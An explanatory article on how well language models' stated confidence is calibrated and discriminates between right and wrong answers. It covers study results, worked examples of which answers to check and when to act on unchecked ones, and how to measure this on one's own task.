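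People sometimes make too little use of AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true with the help of calibrated probabilities from GPT-4o. When the probability was close to 0% or 100%, they were right less often than if they had followed it. The participants gave the AI's probability about the right weight, so the researchers attribute the lower accuracy to participants' overconfidence in their own information. These participants saw a number and could form a view of their own, whereas the volunteers who trusted GPT-3.5 too much saw a persuasive text on subjects they mostly knew little about.

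### Discrimination or accuracy

A user who can choose between models may have to trade accuracy against discrimination. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculate what an ideal user would gain from each. Let h be the user's chance of being right alone and a the model's accuracy. The user follows the model whenever its confidence is high enough to make its answer more likely to be right than the user's own. If R is the share of the model's right answers that fall below this switching point, and W the share of its wrong answers that do, then

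final accuracy = h × (a × R + (1 − a) × W) + a × (1 − R)

The first part covers questions where users keep their own answer, and the second covers the model's right answers that users accept. Better discrimination lowers R and raises W. With h at 55%, a at 66% and an AUROC of 0.89, R is 0.13 and W is 0.73, which gives a final accuracy of 76%.

In a test of the theory, 110 people judged which of four colours was most common in a moving cloud of dots. Their initial choices were right 55% of the time on average. They then saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AI assistants and could revise their choice.

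| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | Final accuracy, ideal user | Final accuracy, participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The "ideal user" column assumes a 55% chance of being right on every question. Participants could do slightly better than the column's figures because they found some questions easier than others.

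The assistant with 55% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99 was no more accurate than the participants, yet it helped them significantly more than an assistant with 66% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.89. Discrimination can therefore matter more than accuracy. But an AUROC of 0.99 is far above what chatbots usually achieve with stated confidence, mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. Participants gained only two percentage points over roughly that range, from 0.50 to 0.76. They also learned the right answer after every question, so they could find out how far to trust the assistant's confidence, which chatbot users often can't do.

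Discrimination is no longer an advantage if the user knows nothing about the subject. Such a user should always follow the model, so only its accuracy matters.

*Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which two people made better joint decisions by sharing their confidence, provided that they were about equally good at the task. Pairs whose confidence discriminated better between right and wrong answers gained more. Lee and colleagues propose that an AI system should report its long-run discrimination on a task along with its confidence in each answer. They outline experiments to test this but report none. The proposal makes sense, because a user who sees "90%" can't tell from that number alone whether the system reports 90% for every answer.

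### Twenty checks for a hundred answers

Suppose a model has answered 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and the user has time to check 20. Checking at random would find four of the 20 errors on average. Checking the 20 answers with the lowest confidence would find more on average, if confidence discriminates between right and wrong answers. The table assumes a bell-shaped distribution of confidence for each of the two.

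| AUROC | Errors found | Errors left | Share of the 80 unchecked answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 5.7 | 14.3 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 7.8 | 12.2 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 92% |
| 1.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 100% |

An AUROC of 0.7 nearly doubles the number of errors found, but more than half are still missed. The number found also depends on where the errors fall in the confidence ranking. If the 20 least confident answers are all correct, the next 20 are all wrong and the 60 most confident are all correct, the AUROC is 0.75, but checking the 20 least confident answers finds no errors.

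The level of confidence doesn't affect which answers the user checks, but it does affect what the user does with the other 80. Say the checks found ten errors and ten remain, so 70 of the 80 unchecked answers, or 87.5%, are right. A user who acts on an answer earns $1 if it is right and loses $19 if it is wrong, so acting pays only if the answer has more than a 95% chance of being right. If the model's confidence is 97% for all 80 answers, a user who trusts it will act on them and lose 10 × $19 − 70 × $1 = $120. If it is 88%, the user won't act on any of them and will lose nothing.

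### What a fixed correction can repair

The model that states 97% is easy to correct once someone has measured how often it is right. A fixed rule can turn its 97% into 88% and adjust its other values in the same way. If the rule keeps the values in the same order and makes no two of them equal, the AUROC and the list of 20 answers to check don't change. Platt scaling, which Alur and colleagues applied to forecasts, is such a rule.

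For the same reason, the rule can't create discrimination. If a model states 97% for all 100 answers and 80 are correct, changing every value to 80% reduces the ECE to zero, but the user still doesn't know which 20 are wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues found the same separation when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini. Training the model to match its confidence to its measured accuracy improved calibration but not discrimination.

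Li and Steyvers write that improving discrimination typically requires changing a model's architecture or training. Claude Sonnet 4's discrimination improved when it was asked to hedge, which suggests that changing the prompt can sometimes be enough, although refusals may explain part of the improvement. A new prompt can draw out information that was missing from the model's stated confidence, which a fixed correction cannot do.

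A correction can also fail when the task changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with a given stated confidence is right are

odds = (share of all answers right / share wrong) × (frequency of that confidence among right answers / frequency among wrong answers)

In the example, the first factor is 80/20 = 4. The model stated 97% for 70 of its 80 right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so the second factor is 0.875 / 0.5 = 1.75. Multiplying the two factors gives odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. On a harder task where the model gets only half the answers right, the first factor drops to 1. Even if the second factor and the AUROC stay the same, the odds fall to 1.75 to 1, or 64%, but the correction still turns 97% into 88%.

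Someone who knows the accuracy on the new task can adjust the first factor, but the second may change as well. Confidence usually falls less than accuracy as questions get harder (the hard-easy effect), which is a reason to expect problems. Problems may also have causes other than difficulty. For example, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini became worse calibrated on common misconceptions even though it discriminated better.

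### Using stated confidence or ignoring it

Defenders of stated confidence can argue that it is worth using because it is easy to get and can direct a user's attention even when it isn't calibrated. Users who can't check every answer have to choose which ones to check, and even a mediocre ranking is better than a random one. Experiments also show that dividing work by confidence can improve accuracy. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to accept GPT-4o's verdict when it was confident and give people the uncertain statements. This policy was significantly more accurate than leaving everything to the model. On the uncertain statements, people who saw the model's probability did hardly any better than people who didn't, so most of the benefit came from how the statements were divided between the model and people.

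One argument for ignoring a model's stated confidence is that it often carries no information. In the trivia quiz run by Cash and colleagues, Claude Haiku 3.5 had an AUROC of 0.48, which is about chance, and users can't tell this from the percentages. Users who check only the doubtful answers also miss the confident errors, which are the ones they are most likely to act on. Stated confidence partly reflects how hard a question is for models in general, and a second model could supply that information too. Token probabilities or repeated answers often discriminate better. Displaying a percentage can also do harm, because it can raise people's trust without making their decisions more accurate, as Lee and colleagues point out.

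Involving people also improves accuracy less when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

The objections are convincing when people take a model's percentages at face value on a task where nobody has tested them. They are much weaker when people use confidence to decide what to check, and a test has shown that this finds more errors than checking at random. The fact-checking result also supports calibrated probabilities, but a chatbot's raw percentages are often not calibrated.

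### What to measure on one's own task

A test needs a sample of real questions from the task, with verified answers. The model version, prompt and conversation layout should match actual use, since each can change the stated confidence.

For a user with limited time, the most useful figure is the share of errors found by checking as many of the least confident answers as time allows. Two rankings with the same AUROC can differ on this figure. The estimate is more precise when the sample contains more errors. If the checks find 10 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. If they find 50 of 100, it runs from about 40% to 60%. The user can test on the same sample whether a simpler rule, such as checking every answer that a second model disagrees with, finds more errors.

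Finding out whether it is safe to act on unchecked answers takes a separate measurement. The user first has to decide what accuracy would be good enough, given the harm an error could do, and then verify a random sample of the answers that would normally go unchecked. If all 59 answers in a sample are right, that is fairly good evidence that the accuracy is above 95%, because at 95% accuracy a sample of that size would be error-free less than 5% of the time. The user has to keep sampling during normal use, because someone who checks only the doubtful answers won't notice if the confident ones become less accurate.

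If people make the final decision, the organisation deploying the model also has to compare their decisions with and without the displayed confidence. Good discrimination in the model does not guarantee better decisions, as with the volunteers who spotted GPT-3.5's doubtful answers but couldn't correct them. The organisation needs to test again when the model version or the mix of questions changes, starting with calibration, which can fail even when the model's confidence ranks answers as well as before.
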